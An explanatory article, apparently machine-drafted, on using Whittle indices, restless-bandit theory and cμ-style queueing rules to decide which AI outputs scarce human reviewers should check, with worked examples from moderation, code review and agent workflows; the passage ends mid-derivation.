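# Whittle-index thresholds for sending AI outputs to scarce human reviewers

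## What is being rationed when people review AI outputs?

AI systems produce answers, code changes, proposed actions and moderation decisions faster than people can check them. Each of these items is an *output*, and a *review* is one person's check of one output. A review takes reviewer time and may catch an error. An organisation with more outputs than reviewer time has to choose which to review, and each review it starts keeps the other outputs waiting longer. One tool for this choice is the Whittle index, which comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems with limited resources. The index scores each waiting item by the value of giving it the scarce resource now rather than later. A reviewer takes up an output if its score is at least a threshold that reflects how scarce reviewer time is. Much of the evidence on such rules comes from related problems, such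 as content moderation and health outreach, rather than from the review of AI outputs.

### Approval before release, checking after release

In some workflows, a person must approve every output before it leaves the organisation. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes this as common practice for marketing images, customer-service replies and code, and as a requirement for documents such as medical summaries and financial reports. The paper models the workflow as a queue in which AI workers finish tasks, the results wait for a human reviewer, and any result that fails review goes back for rework. Errors in a waiting output harm nobody outside the organisation, because nobody outside has seen it, but whoever asked for the output has to wait longer.

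In other workflows, such as moderation on large social platforms, the output takes effect at once and a person may review it later. People write most of the posts, and the AI output is the decision to keep a post up or take it down. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models that decision as applying from the moment the post arrives until a reviewer reverses it. Even if nobody is waiting for an answer, a harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and a harmless post removed by mistake is a loss in every period it stays down.

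Platforms for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, mix the two arrangements. OpenAI built its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for the user's confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Operator took most other steps without human involvement. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic have warned that people who are constantly asked for confirmation start to approve requests without looking closely.

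Both workflows involve three separate decisions, which Lykouris and Weng call admission, scheduling and classification. Admission determines whether an output goes to review. Scheduling determines which waiting output a free reviewer takes next. Classification determines what happens to outputs that no person reviews. In Lykouris and Weng's setting, it is the choice to keep or remove a post based only on the AI system's estimate.

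A *review threshold* is the lowest error probability, or the lowest index, at which an output goes to a reviewer. A *priority rule* ranks the waiting outputs and puts the highest first. A priority rule alone will always give the reviewer something to do, even when nothing in the queue is worth the time. Both rules depend on what the firm does with unreviewed outputs, because a review changes something only when the reviewer overturns that default. Reviewers help by rescuing good outputs if the default is to discard, and by stopping bad ones if the default is to release, so the same output can be worth reviewing under one default and not the other.

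### How scarce reviewer time is

Lykouris and Weng cite 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for April to June 2023. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, or about seven per second over a 160-hour working month. Meta, Facebook's owner, acknowledged in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that its reviewers could not check everything. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people still produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter of 2025, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Even a rate as low as 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

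The 2023 staffing figure is out of date and probably too high. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company plans to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's account of "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. Meta disputes that its moderation has suffered. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reproduces a company statement that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. In either case, the amount of reviewer time is partly a choice, and Meta is choosing to reduce it.

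Software offers more direct evidence, because AI writes the work being reviewed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, analyzing 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the main code). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 AI was writing about 90% of pull requests, and their number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

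The company kept up largely by having people review less of the work. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. They wrote comments on about 21% of all pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half.

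The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%, so about 1.7 times as many pull requests received comments, from 1.5 times as many reviewers. The number of commented pull requests per reviewer therefore hardly changed, which fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Approvals kept up with the volume, but comments did not. Comments are an imperfect proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but they suggest that this company was short of careful attention rather than the capacity to click "approve".

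Delays also grew. Among merged changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to completion at the peak, compared with about 63 before the surge and about 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more changes bypassed the slow queue.

It is less clear what the company lost by this. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which could mean that many of the skipped reviews would have caught little. It could also mean that reverts are too coarse a measure, since He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture incidents or long-term maintainability. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and an unusual push to adopt the tools. He and colleagues leave open how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output.

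### The reviewers as a queue

Queueing theory supplies the vocabulary for this kind of shortage. The *arrival rate* is the number of outputs sent to review per hour. The *service rate* is the number of reviews one reviewer can finish per hour; it varies with the material, since a video usually takes longer than a line of text. *Utilisation* is the share of available reviewer time that arriving work takes up:

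utilisation = arrival rate ÷ (number of reviewers × service rate)

Four reviewers who each finish five reviews an hour can handle twenty an hour. If fifteen outputs arrive each hour, utilisation is 75%. If the AI system doubles its production and the firm still sends everything to review, thirty arrive, utilisation is 150%, and the backlog grows by ten every hour. The firm can hire more reviewers, speed up each review, or send fewer outputs. The company that He and colleagues studied had more of its developers reviewing and sent them a smaller share of changes, but it did not review each change faster. Raising the review threshold lowers the arrival rate because the firm sends fewer outputs. Even below 100% utilisation, some outputs wait because arrivals bunch together. The *congestion cost* of one more review is the total cost of the extra waiting it causes for the other outputs.

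Waiting matters even more because outputs expire. *Expiry* is the moment after which reviewing an output no longer helps, either because the harm is done or because the output is no longer in use. Lykouris and Weng give each type of post a lifetime, the number of periods in which people still view it. In one of their examples, a post arrives in every period of an early stretch when no reviewers are on duty. Enough reviewers to handle every post come on duty later, but only after the last post's lifetime has ended. Total capacity covers total demand, but no policy can review a single post in time. Reviewer hours cannot be stored, so a monthly average can hide a shortage during the hours when review would still help.

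### What one review costs

The *opportunity cost* of a review is the value of the best other use of the reviewer's time. It is usually a better measure of the review's cost than the reviewer's salary.

Suppose a finance team has one reviewer with a free half-hour before noon, enough for one review, and that reviews catch every error. Two outputs are waiting. One is an internal summary of a contract, with a 30% chance of an error that would cost $100 to fix later. The other is a payment instruction that goes out at noon, with a 5% chance of an error that would cost $4,000. Reviewing the summary saves $30 on average, and reviewing the payment saves $200. Choosing the summary would therefore leave the team $170 worse off on average, even though it is six times as likely to contain an error. The next day, a similar summary arrives, there are no payments, and the reviewer would otherwise be idle.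 Reviewing the summary now displaces no other work, so the team gains the full $30. The *price of reviewer time*, written λ, is the value of the work that a review displaces, per unit of time. It was $200 per half-hour on the first day and zero on the second.

A fixed confidence cut-off does not account for this price. Under the rule "review anything with confidence below 80%", the summary goes to the reviewer on both days and the payment never does. Ranking by expected loss instead of confidence accounts for the stakes, but a fixed cut-off can still be too high for one day or too low for another. A cut-off of $100 correctly reserves the first morning for the payment but leaves the reviewer idle on the second. A cut-off of $25 uses the second day but sends both outputs to review on the first, when there is time for only one.

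Moderation platforms have typically used some version of a rule with two cut-offs, according to Lykouris and Weng. The system removes posts with high estimated harm, keeps those with low estimated harm, and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed cut-offs cannot adjust to swings in posting and staffing, and they dispute that borderline posts are the right ones to send. In their model, each post has a harm score, which is negative if the post is benign, and the AI system has only the distribution of scores for posts of that type. Suppose posts of one type score +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. Their average is zero, which is on the border, but keeping one unreviewed causes an expected harm of 0.05 per period. Posts of another type score +1 or −3 with equal chance. Their average of −1 looks safely benign, so the system keeps them, at an expected harm of 0.5 each per period.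 Reviewing a post of this second type therefore prevents ten times as much expected harm, assuming equal lifetimes and review times.

### Frozen and restless arms

The finance example involved two outputs and one half-hour. With many outputs and a stream of half-hours, the team must also consider what happens to the outputs it leaves for later. Bandit theory, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, studies such choices. A player faces several machines, can play only some of them at a time, and wants the largest total reward. Each machine is called an *arm*, and here an arm is one output that could be reviewed. An arm's *state* is the information the model uses to predict what happens to that arm next. For a code change, the state might be its estimated error probability, the hours it has waited, and the number of other changes that build on it.

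The standard theory makes the *Markov assumption* that, once the current state is known, the past doesn't help predict what comes next. Two code changes in the same state have the same prospects, however they got there. If the history matters, say because one author's last three changes were faulty, the modeller has to add it to the state.

In an ordinary bandit, an arm doesn't change state or earn anything while the player leaves it alone. If P₀(s′ | s) is the probability that an unplayed arm moves from state s to state s′, then P₀(s | s) = 1. This model fits an AI-written draft in a folder that nobody opens, because a review next week will find the same draft, with the same errors and the same consequences.

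The state of most outputs changes while they wait for review, even if nobody touches them. Suppose an AI tool adds a change to a company's code on Monday without review, with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A flaw found on Monday takes one hour to repair. By Wednesday, other developers have built on the change, and the repair takes five hours. On Friday the software ships, and from then on the flaw takes 20 hours of work whether or not a reviewer finds it. A Monday review saves 19 hours if there is a flaw, or 1.9 hours on average. A Wednesday review saves 1.5 hours on average, and a review after the software ships saves nothing.

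A *restless bandit* allows for this: P₀ can take any form, so neglected arms can keep changing and adding losses. Approval before release is restless too, since a customer who waits long enough for an answer gives up. This more realistic model requires more computation, because finding the best schedule means considering the joint state of all the outputs. If 100 outputs are waiting and each has ten possible states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, far too many to compare one by one.

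## How does the Whittle index put a price on a scarce resource?

In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way to avoid dealing with the huge number of joint states. The decision-maker sets a charge for using the resource and decides for each arm separately whether using it is worth the charge, rather than comparing whole schedules. If the arms together use more of the resource than is available, the charge is too low.

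### One large problem becomes many small ones

Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, gives the construction in its standard form. There are N arms, and the decision-maker serves exactly M of them in every period. Write Aₙ = 1 for serving arm n and Aₙ = 0 for leaving it alone. The arm's reward, r(Xₙ, Aₙ), depends on its state Xₙ and on that choice, and so do the probabilities of its next state. The goal is the highest total reward per period in the long run, subject to

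A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N = M in every period.

This constraint is all that connects the arms. Without it, the decision-maker could plan for each arm alone.

Suppose a factory has six mills, six presses and two repair technicians. A working mill earns $100 a day and has a 20% chance of breaking down by the next day. A working press earns $200 a day and has a 50% chance of breaking down. A broken machine earns nothing until a technician has spent a day repairing it. On average, a repaired mill works for five days and earns $500, while a repaired press works for two days and earns $400. Keeping up with all the repairs would take three technicians on average, one for the mills and two for the presses.

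Whittle first relaxes the constraint, so that the decision-maker has to serve M arms on average instead of in every period. The factory may now use four technicians on a bad day and none on a quiet one. Any schedule that obeys the strict constraint also obeys the relaxed one, so the best relaxed result is an upper bound on what the factory can earn under the strict constraint.

He then attaches a multiplier λ to the relaxed constraint, a standard technique called *Lagrangian relaxation*. The quantity to maximise becomes the long-run average of

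[r(X₁, A₁) − λA₁] + … + [r(X_N, A_N) − λA_N] + λM.

For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, and each bracket involves only one arm. The decision-maker can therefore solve N separate problems, one for each arm. In each problem, the arm earns its usual reward and is charged λ whenever it uses the resource. The earlier queue of 100 outputs becomes 100 problems of ten states each.

Every λ gives an upper bound, and the best λ gives the lowest one. At a charge of $300 per technician-day, all repairs are worthwhile. After the charge, the mills earn $200 a day in total and the presses another $200, and λM adds $600, so the bound is $1,000. At $500, no repair earns more than its charge, and the bound is again $1,000. At $400, the mills earn $100 after the charge, the presses break even, and λM is $800, so the bound falls to $900. The relaxed factory earns this same amount if one technician's time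 goes to the mills and the other's to as many presses as possible. Putting the presses first would take up both technicians and earn only $800. The best λ, $400, is the price of technician time, because one more mill repair would displace a press repair worth that much.

Whittle read λ as a subsidy that an arm earns in each period the decision-maker leaves it alone. In *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems*, Glazebrook and colleagues describe λ as "a subsidy for passivity or a charge for service". The two readings lead to the same decisions, because −λA and λ(1 − A) differ only by the constant λ. The charge is the more natural reading for reviewers, because each output they review takes up some of their limited time.

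### The charge at which serving and leaving tie

To find an arm's index, take the arm alone under a charge λ. Let g be its best average reward per period, net of charges, and let h(x) measure how much better or worse off the arm is for starting in state x. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, gives the equation that links them. Written with a charge instead of a subsidy, g + h(x) is the larger of

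- serving: r(x, 1) − λ + Σ P₁(y | x) h(y)
- leaving: r(x, 0) + Σ P₀(y | x) h(y)

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of moving to state y with and without service, and the sums run over all states y. The Whittle index W(x) is the charge at which the two lines are equal:

W(x) = r(x, 1) − r(x, 0) + Σ [P₁(y | x) − P₀(y | x)] h(y)

The first two terms are the immediate gain from service, and the sum is the effect of service on the future. Repairing a broken mill earns nothing that day, so the mill's $500 index comes entirely from the future. A broken press has an index of $400, so it ranks below the mill even though it would rank above it by daily earnings. A working machine has an index of zero because a technician can do nothing for it.

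The values h(y) already include the charges for any service the arm will need later, all at the same λ. Assuming a constant charge causes problems, which are discussed below.

The calculation uses neither M nor any information about other arms. Zamir and Hou (2026), in *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, extend the index to arms with their own service requirements and point out that this independence suits systems in which arms often join and leave. Outputs frequently enter and leave a review queue, so they fit this description.

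### A threshold and a ranking

The index supports two rules. The first, "serve every arm whose index is at least λ", solves the relaxed problem, provided that the decision-maker serves arms exactly at λ just often enough to use M units on average. But it does not enforce the strict limit, so on a day when four mills are broken, it calls for at least four repairs from two technicians.

For the real problem, Whittle proposed serving the M arms with the highest indices. This ranking always respects the limit and does not need λ, but like any priority rule, it has no cut-off. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2021), in *LP-based policies for restless bandits*, describe a standard remedy, which is to add dummy arms that never change or earn anything. These arms have an index of zero, so a reviewer stays idle rather than receiving an output with a negative index.

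The ranking is a heuristic and can go wrong. If the factory had only one mill, one press and one technician, the index would put the mill first when both machines were broken, and the factory would earn an average of $209.80 a day. Repairing the press first would earn $212.40. The technician is busy only about half the time, so the second machine usually waits just one day, and a day without the press costs twice as much as a day without the mill. Ranking by the value of a repair is right when repairs are scarce, but here they are plentiful, so the cost of waiting matters more.

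### When no single price exists

The threshold rule assumes that each state has a single tie point, a charge below which serving the arm is best and above which leaving it alone is best. *Indexability* guarantees this by requiring that once leaving the arm alone is best in a state, it remains best at every higher charge.

The condition can fail, even though it sounds as if it should always hold. In one example, an AI system drafts a contract. A one-hour review today would save $100 on average. A two-hour review tomorrow, once the supporting documents arrive, would save $120. After that, the contract is signed and review is useless.

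| Charge per hour | Net gain from reviewing today | Net gain from reviewing tomorrow | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | $100 | Leave |
| $50 | $50 | $20 | Review |
| $150 | −$50 | −$180 | Leave |

Raising the charge from $10 to $50 makes the draft worth reviewing today, because a higher hourly charge favours the shorter review. Reviewing the draft today and leaving it are equally good at two charges, $20 and $100, and no single index gives the right decision at every charge. With an index of $100, the threshold rule reviews the draft today at a charge of $10, when waiting is better. With an index of $20, it leaves the draft alone at a charge of $50, when reviewing today is better.

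Published definitions of indexability are often loose. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, point out that several policies can be optimal at the same charge, so a definition has to specify which of them it covers. Their definition covers all of them, requiring any optimal policy at a lower charge to serve every state that any optimal policy at a higher charge serves. Their algorithm tests this condition and computes the indices in under a second for an arm with 1,000 states, and in under ten minutes for one with 15,000.

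A modeller who knows an arm's transition probabilities has little reason to assume indexability without testing for it. Proving indexability for a whole family of arms is harder. Whittle knew of no simple sufficient conditions, but *Restless bandits* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) has since provided two general ones. Niño-Mora notes that many applied papers base their argument for indexability on a form of the optimal policy that they assume without proof.

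Non-indexable arms seem to be rare. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2020), in *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic Optimality of Whittle Index Policy*, generated 10 million random arms for each number of states from three to seven. They found 653 non-indexable arms with three states, 81 with four, five with five, and none with six or seven. Arms with two states are always indexable. These figures are weaker evidence for review, because the contract has deadlines and a fixed sequence of steps, and random transition probabilities almost never produce either.

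### Frozen arms and the Gittins index

If an arm's state doesn't change while nobody serves it, the Whittle index reduces to the older *Gittins index*. Suppose leaving such an arm alone is the best choice today at charge λ. Tomorrow the state and the charge will be the same, so leaving it alone will be best again, and likewise on every later day. Leaving the arm alone once therefore amounts to retiring it, which is worth zero.

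The only alternative is to serve the arm for a while and then retire it. The tie point is therefore the highest charge at which some period of service breaks even:

index = the highest achievable value of (expected reward during service ÷ expected time in service)

with both quantities discounted if later rewards count for less. This ratio is the Gittins index. Weber gives the example of two jobs, one that pays 9 after five periods of work and one that pays 6 after two. With almost no discounting, their indices are 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 and 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so the smaller payment comes first.

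Gittins and Jones proved that serving the arm with the highest index is optimal when rewards are discounted and the decision-maker serves one arm at a time while the others stay frozen. The argument fails for restless arms, because an arm that is not worth serving today may be worth serving tomorrow.

### What has been proved for restless arms

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the restless problem is PSPACE-hard, even when every transition is certain. It is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. If they are right, no fast method can find the exact optimum in every case, though some rules may still come close to it.

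Whittle conjectured that his ranking's reward per arm comes arbitrarily close to the relaxed bound as N and M grow in fixed proportion. Weber and Weiss (1990) proved this in *On an index policy for restless bandits* under a further condition. In a very large population, chance events average out, so the share of arms in each state follows a predictable path. The condition is that this path leads to the same equilibrium, called a *global attractor*, from every starting point.

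Indexability does not guarantee that the ranking's reward approaches the relaxed bound as the number of arms grows. Weber describes an indexable arm with four states for which the bound is 10 per period and the ranking yields 9.9993, however many arms there are. The loss is 0.007%, and Weber and Weiss expected other counterexamples to be rare and similarly small.

Gast and colleagues showed that, with N arms, the ranking's gap per arm to the relaxed bound is at most b·e^(−cN) if the arms are indexable and the equilibrium is a global attractor. The positive constants b and c depend on the arms and on the share served. The result also requires that the service limit does not fall exactly between two states in the ranking. If it does, so that arms in the top-ranked states use up the available service exactly, the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√N.

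They also found three-state arms whose population never settles. In their three examples, a surplus of arms in one state becomes a larger shortage in the next period, until the population alternates between two patterns. The ranking's average reward is then the average over the cycle, which is generally below the optimum, and in two of the examples the loss grew as they added arms. About 0.1% of the random three-state arms had an unstable equilibrium for at least one level of service, and none of the seven-state arms did.

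In these three examples, every arm changes state at the same moment. When Gast and colleagues let the same arms change at separate moments, with the same indices, the cycles disappeared. Verloop (2016), in *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits*, cites a proof that identical indexable arms with at most three states always settle in the continuous-time model. A team that assigns all its reviews each morning is closer to the version with cycles than a team whose reviewers take a new output whenever they finish one.

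Zhang and Frazier (2022), in *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms*, observe that most work using the index never proves it asymptotically optimal for the problem at hand. *Lag* (2026), a paper on assigning reusable resources, still describes the global attractor property as hard to verify analytically and usually supported by numerical evidence. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a broad class of policies, including Whittle's, to approach the relaxed optimum.

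### How indexable arms can defeat the index

Larger failures appear outside the long-run setting of these theorems. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which health workers phone patients. There are 2n patients but only n calls per period, and a patient who goes a period without a call drops out for good. Half of the patients are "greedy". One call keeps them engaged for one period, worth 1, and then they drop out even if called again. The other half are "reliable" and stay engaged for as long as the calls continue, with each period worth slightly less, 1 − ε.

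Let γ be the weight on a reward that arrives one period later. A call to a greedy patient incurs a charge of λ now and returns γ, so the index is γ. A call to a reliable patient returns γ(1 − ε), and then the same choice recurs at the same charge. If the first call is not worth the charge, neither are the later ones, so the index is γ(1 − ε), just below that of the greedy patients. Ranking by index therefore sends all n calls in the first period to greedy patients. The reliable patients drop out, and the greedy ones drop out a period later, leaving no patients to call.

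Calling the reliable patients instead would yield (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − γ) times as much. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that is almost 20 times as much, and adding more patients does not narrow the gap.

The index fails here because it charges the same λ in every period, although calls are scarce only in the first. Afterwards the greedy patients no longer compete for calls, so the right price is zero, but the index still charges the reliable patients the full λ for every future call. The same mistake could occur in a review team with a morning rush and a quiet afternoon, if an output needs some attention in the morning and more in the afternoon.

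Ghosh and colleagues then changed the example so that patients can return after dropping out. In their simulations the population always settled, which suggests that the long-run guarantee applies. Over 20 periods, however, the ranking still earned 7.41 when at least 9.11 was possible. When patients moved between states more slowly, it earned 3.04 against at least 9.32, with γ = 0.95. The guarantee concerns the average over an unlimited future, and these populations took too long to approach equilibrium. A review queue may also fail to reach equilibrium before a product launch or security incident is over.

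### Planning with a different price in each period

Linear programming avoids both the constant charge and the need for indexability. Let yₛₐ(t) be the expected share of arms that are in state s in period t and receive action a, where 1 means service and 0 means none. The planner chooses these shares to maximise total expected reward, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- The shares in the first period match the current population.
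- The share in each state in period t + 1 follows from the shares in period t and the transition probabilities.
- The total share served in each period is M/N.

The reward and constraints are linear in the shares, so standard software can solve the problem quickly. Each period's limit on service has its own multiplier, so the price can be high in the first period and zero afterwards. In the patient example, this plan gives the calls to the reliable patients. It also handles the contract, because it doesn't require an arm to respond to a higher charge in a consistent direction.

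The plan's shares are usually not whole numbers of arms, so the planner must round them. Ghosh and colleagues round down, carry out the first period of the plan, observe what happened and solve again. For a fixed horizon, their method's shortfall from the optimum grows at most in proportion to √N, while total reward typically grows in proportion to N. Gast and colleagues' study of LP-based policies also found that solving again in each period generally beats following one plan, especially if the estimated transition probabilities are wrong.

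For the long run, Verloop derives a fixed ranking of states from a linear program. If the arms are indexable, Whittle's ranking is one of the possible results. The method doesn't require indexability, but it still needs a global attractor. Hong, Xie and colleagues, in *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption*, replace the global attractor condition with weaker ones that are easier to verify, and their policy keeps the exponentially small gap.

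These methods lose the independence of the Whittle index, which can be computed for a new output without any information about the rest of the queue. The finite-horizon program takes the whole current population as input, so its plan can change whenever that population changes.

### What "many arms" means for three reviewers

In the theorems, M grows along with N, but a team of three reviewers facing 10,000 outputs has a large N and a small M. A two-state example from Gast and colleagues lets us calculate the effect of having so few reviewers. Applied to review, the example has N places in a queue, each of which receives a new output every period. An output is serious with some fixed probability. Reviewing a serious output is worth 1, and reviewing any other is worth 0. Outputs that nobody reviews expire at the end of the period.

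Here the index ranking is the best possible rule because it takes serious outputs first. It still falls short of the relaxed bound because reviewers cannot save spare time from a quiet period for a busy one. Gast and colleagues use a probability of 50% and enough capacity to serve half of the arms. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

| Reviewers | Outputs per period | Chance that an output is serious | Serious outputs reviewed per period | Share of relaxed bound |
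|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 2.53 | 84% |
| 3 | 12 | 50% | 2.98 | 99% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.33 | 78% |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 28.5 | 95% |
| 300 | 600 | 50% | 295 | 98% |

With 12 outputs, the three reviewers almost always have at least three serious ones to review, and the relaxed bound is nearly exact. With 10,000 outputs, three are serious on average, but the number varies from period to period, and the team does worse than with six. A long queue does not help if few of its outputs deserve a review. For a small team, the relaxed bound is a good guide when there are clearly more or clearly fewer serious outputs than reviewers, and a poor one when the two numbers are about equal.

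Gast and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a three-state arm. With 10 to 50 arms, the ranking came within 0.1% of the optimum in good cases and within about 4% when the limit on service fell exactly between two states. The gap per arm halved with every five or six additional arms when 20% of the arms could be served, but took about 23 additional arms to halve when 30% or 50% could be served.

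The guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues prove for their linear-programming method is too loose to be useful at this scale. For 12 identical arms with five states and two actions over 20 periods, it allows a loss of about 5,800 times the largest reward an arm can earn in one period, but the total reward cannot exceed 240 times that amount. The method may still work well for a small team.

A small team can also compute the true optimum. If the outputs fall into a few types, only the number of each type in each state matters. Twelve identical outputs with five possible states can be arranged in 1,820 ways, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve the strict problem exactly. The team can then compare the index ranking with the optimum on its own numbers instead of relying on a theorem about large populations.

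## What is the Whittle index of an output waiting for review?

To compute a Whittle index, a team needs to know how much harm an output does if nobody reviews it and what a review would change. The index is easiest to compute for an output that the firm has already released and that stays the same until it expires.

### An output that stays the same until it expires

Suppose an AI tool writes the description of a used machine on a sales site. If the description is wrong, the seller spends money answering confused buyers for as long as the listing is up. The output expires when the machine sells, and if no one has corrected the description by then, the seller also has to pay for a return.

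| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the output is wrong | 10% |
| c | Harm per hour while a wrong output stands | $10 |
| δ | Expiry rate per hour | 0.05, or 20 hours on average |
| L | One-off loss if the output is still wrong at expiry | $800 |
| μ | Reviews that one reviewer can finish per hour | 4 |
| q | Chance that a review catches an error | 80% |

The model treats expiry and the end of a review as random events with constant rates, so the chance of a sale in the next hour is the same however long the listing has been up. A known deadline would need a different model. Each output gets at most one review, and reviewers never make a correct output wrong.

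A wrong output that nobody reviews stands for 1/δ hours on average, so the expected harm is

H = p(c/δ + L).

For the listing, H is 10% of ($200 + $800), or $100. Because the rates are constant, the expected future harm stays at $100 until the sale, unless the seller learns something that changes p.

Now suppose that reviewer time carries a charge of λ per hour. A review ends when the reviewer finishes or the output expires, whichever comes first. It therefore lasts 1/(μ + δ) hours on average, and the reviewer finishes in time with probability μ/(μ + δ). A finished review prevents a share q of the remaining harm. Reviewing and never reviewing are equally good if the expected charge equals the expected saving:

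λ/(μ + δ) = qH × μ/(μ + δ)

Multiplying both sides by μ + δ gives the Whittle index:

W = μqH = μqp(c/δ + L)

The Whittle index of an output waiting for review is the expected harm that review prevents per unit of reviewer time. Reviewing the listing takes 15 minutes on average and prevents $80 of expected harm, so its index is $320 per hour. The expected cost of the reviewer's time equals the expected harm prevented at only one hourly charge, so the listing is indexable.

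The listing is worth reviewing if the price of reviewer time is at most $320 an hour. At $160 an hour, a similar listing is worth reviewing if its error probability is at least 5%. A busier team has a higher price and so a higher cut-off. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) reports the same result for reviewers of AI drafts. The factors in the index multiply, so a listing with half the error probability has the same index if its review takes half as long.

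### The cμ and cμ/θ rules

Queueing theorists had a similar formula long before Whittle. Suppose a customer of a given type costs c per hour of waiting, and a server can finish μ such customers per hour. Under the *cμ rule*, the server takes the type with the highest c × μ first. For example, if one job costs $6 per hour of waiting and takes half an hour, its cμ is 12. If another costs $10 per hour and takes two hours, its cμ is 5. Doing the short job first costs $5, because the long one waits half an hour, while doing the long job first costs $12, because the short one waits two hours. Cox and Smith showed that the rule is optimal for a single server if waiting costs grow in proportion to time and nobody leaves the queue.

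The *cμ/θ rule* is for customers who give up waiting at a rate θ. In *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2010), Atar, Giat and Shimkin proved that ranking customers by c × μ ÷ θ comes arbitrarily close to the lowest long-run cost in large, overloaded systems. Some customers in such a system leave without service, so serving one of them saves the whole cost of the remaining wait, which is c/θ on average.

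The cμ/θ rule gives the Whittle index of a released output with no one-off loss if we replace θ with δ and c with the expected harm qpc. Verloop's *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* also covers one-off losses. It ranks customer types by the cost that service saves per unit of service time, which is the same as Whittle's ranking if no two types tie.

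If a person must approve the output before release, c becomes the cost of keeping the requester waiting, and L becomes the loss if the requester gives up. If we ignore rework, a review ends the wait whether the output is right or wrong, so the index is μ(c/δ + L) and doesn't depend on p or q.

If all the harm comes at expiry, dividing by δ gives an index of μqpL, which does not depend on how soon the output expires. Suppose two outputs each have an expected loss of $100 at expiry, and a reviewer who catches every error can finish six reviews an hour. Both outputs have an index of $600, even if one lasts half an hour on average and the other lasts ten hours.

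The tie is correct for a reviewer with an endless supply of equally valuable work. A review of the urgent output is more likely to be too late, but it also ends sooner on average, so both reviews prevent $600 of harm per hour spent. But if these two outputs are the only work, reviewing the urgent one first saves $172 on average, compared with $155 for the reverse order. The cμ rule correctly puts the urgent output first. An expected loss of $100 at expiry is equivalent to $200 per hour for the urgent output and $10 per hour for the other, so their cμ values are 1,200 and 60.

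Hu, Chan and Dong, in *Optimal Scheduling of Proactive Service with Customer Deterioration and Improvement*, found a similar division when they minimized the cost of clearing a backlog. In their model, the best policy follows a version of the cμ/θ rule while the backlog is long and the cμ rule once the queue is nearly empty, and it changes priorities at most once.

### An output that can get worse

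The listing is restless only because it can expire. Other outputs become more harmful while they wait. Suppose an AI system publishes an answer on a company's help page. At first few people read it, and the expected harm is c₁ = $1 per hour. If a popular forum later links to it, the expected harm rises to c₂ = $10 per hour. Both figures include the probability that the answer is wrong.

The answer escalates in this way at a rate of γ = 1 per hour. It expires at a rate of δ = 0.5 per hour, whether or not it has escalated. A reviewer finishes μ = 6 reviews an hour and catches every error. The answer can still escalate or expire during the review.

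After escalation, the answer is the same kind of output as the listing, so its index is

μc₂/δ = 6 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = $120 per hour.

Before escalation, leaving the answer alone does not mean leaving it alone for good, because a reviewer can still take it up if it escalates. Let V₂ be the expected cost of an escalated answer that a reviewer takes up at once, including the charge for the reviewer's time. It costs c₂ + λ per hour until the review finishes or the answer expires:

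V₂ = (c₂ + λ)/(μ + δ)

Let V₁ be the expected cost of leaving the early answer alone and reviewing it only if it escalates. It costs c₁ per hour until it escalates or expires, and the chance that it escalates first is γ/(δ + γ):

V₁ = (c₁ + γV₂)/(δ + γ)

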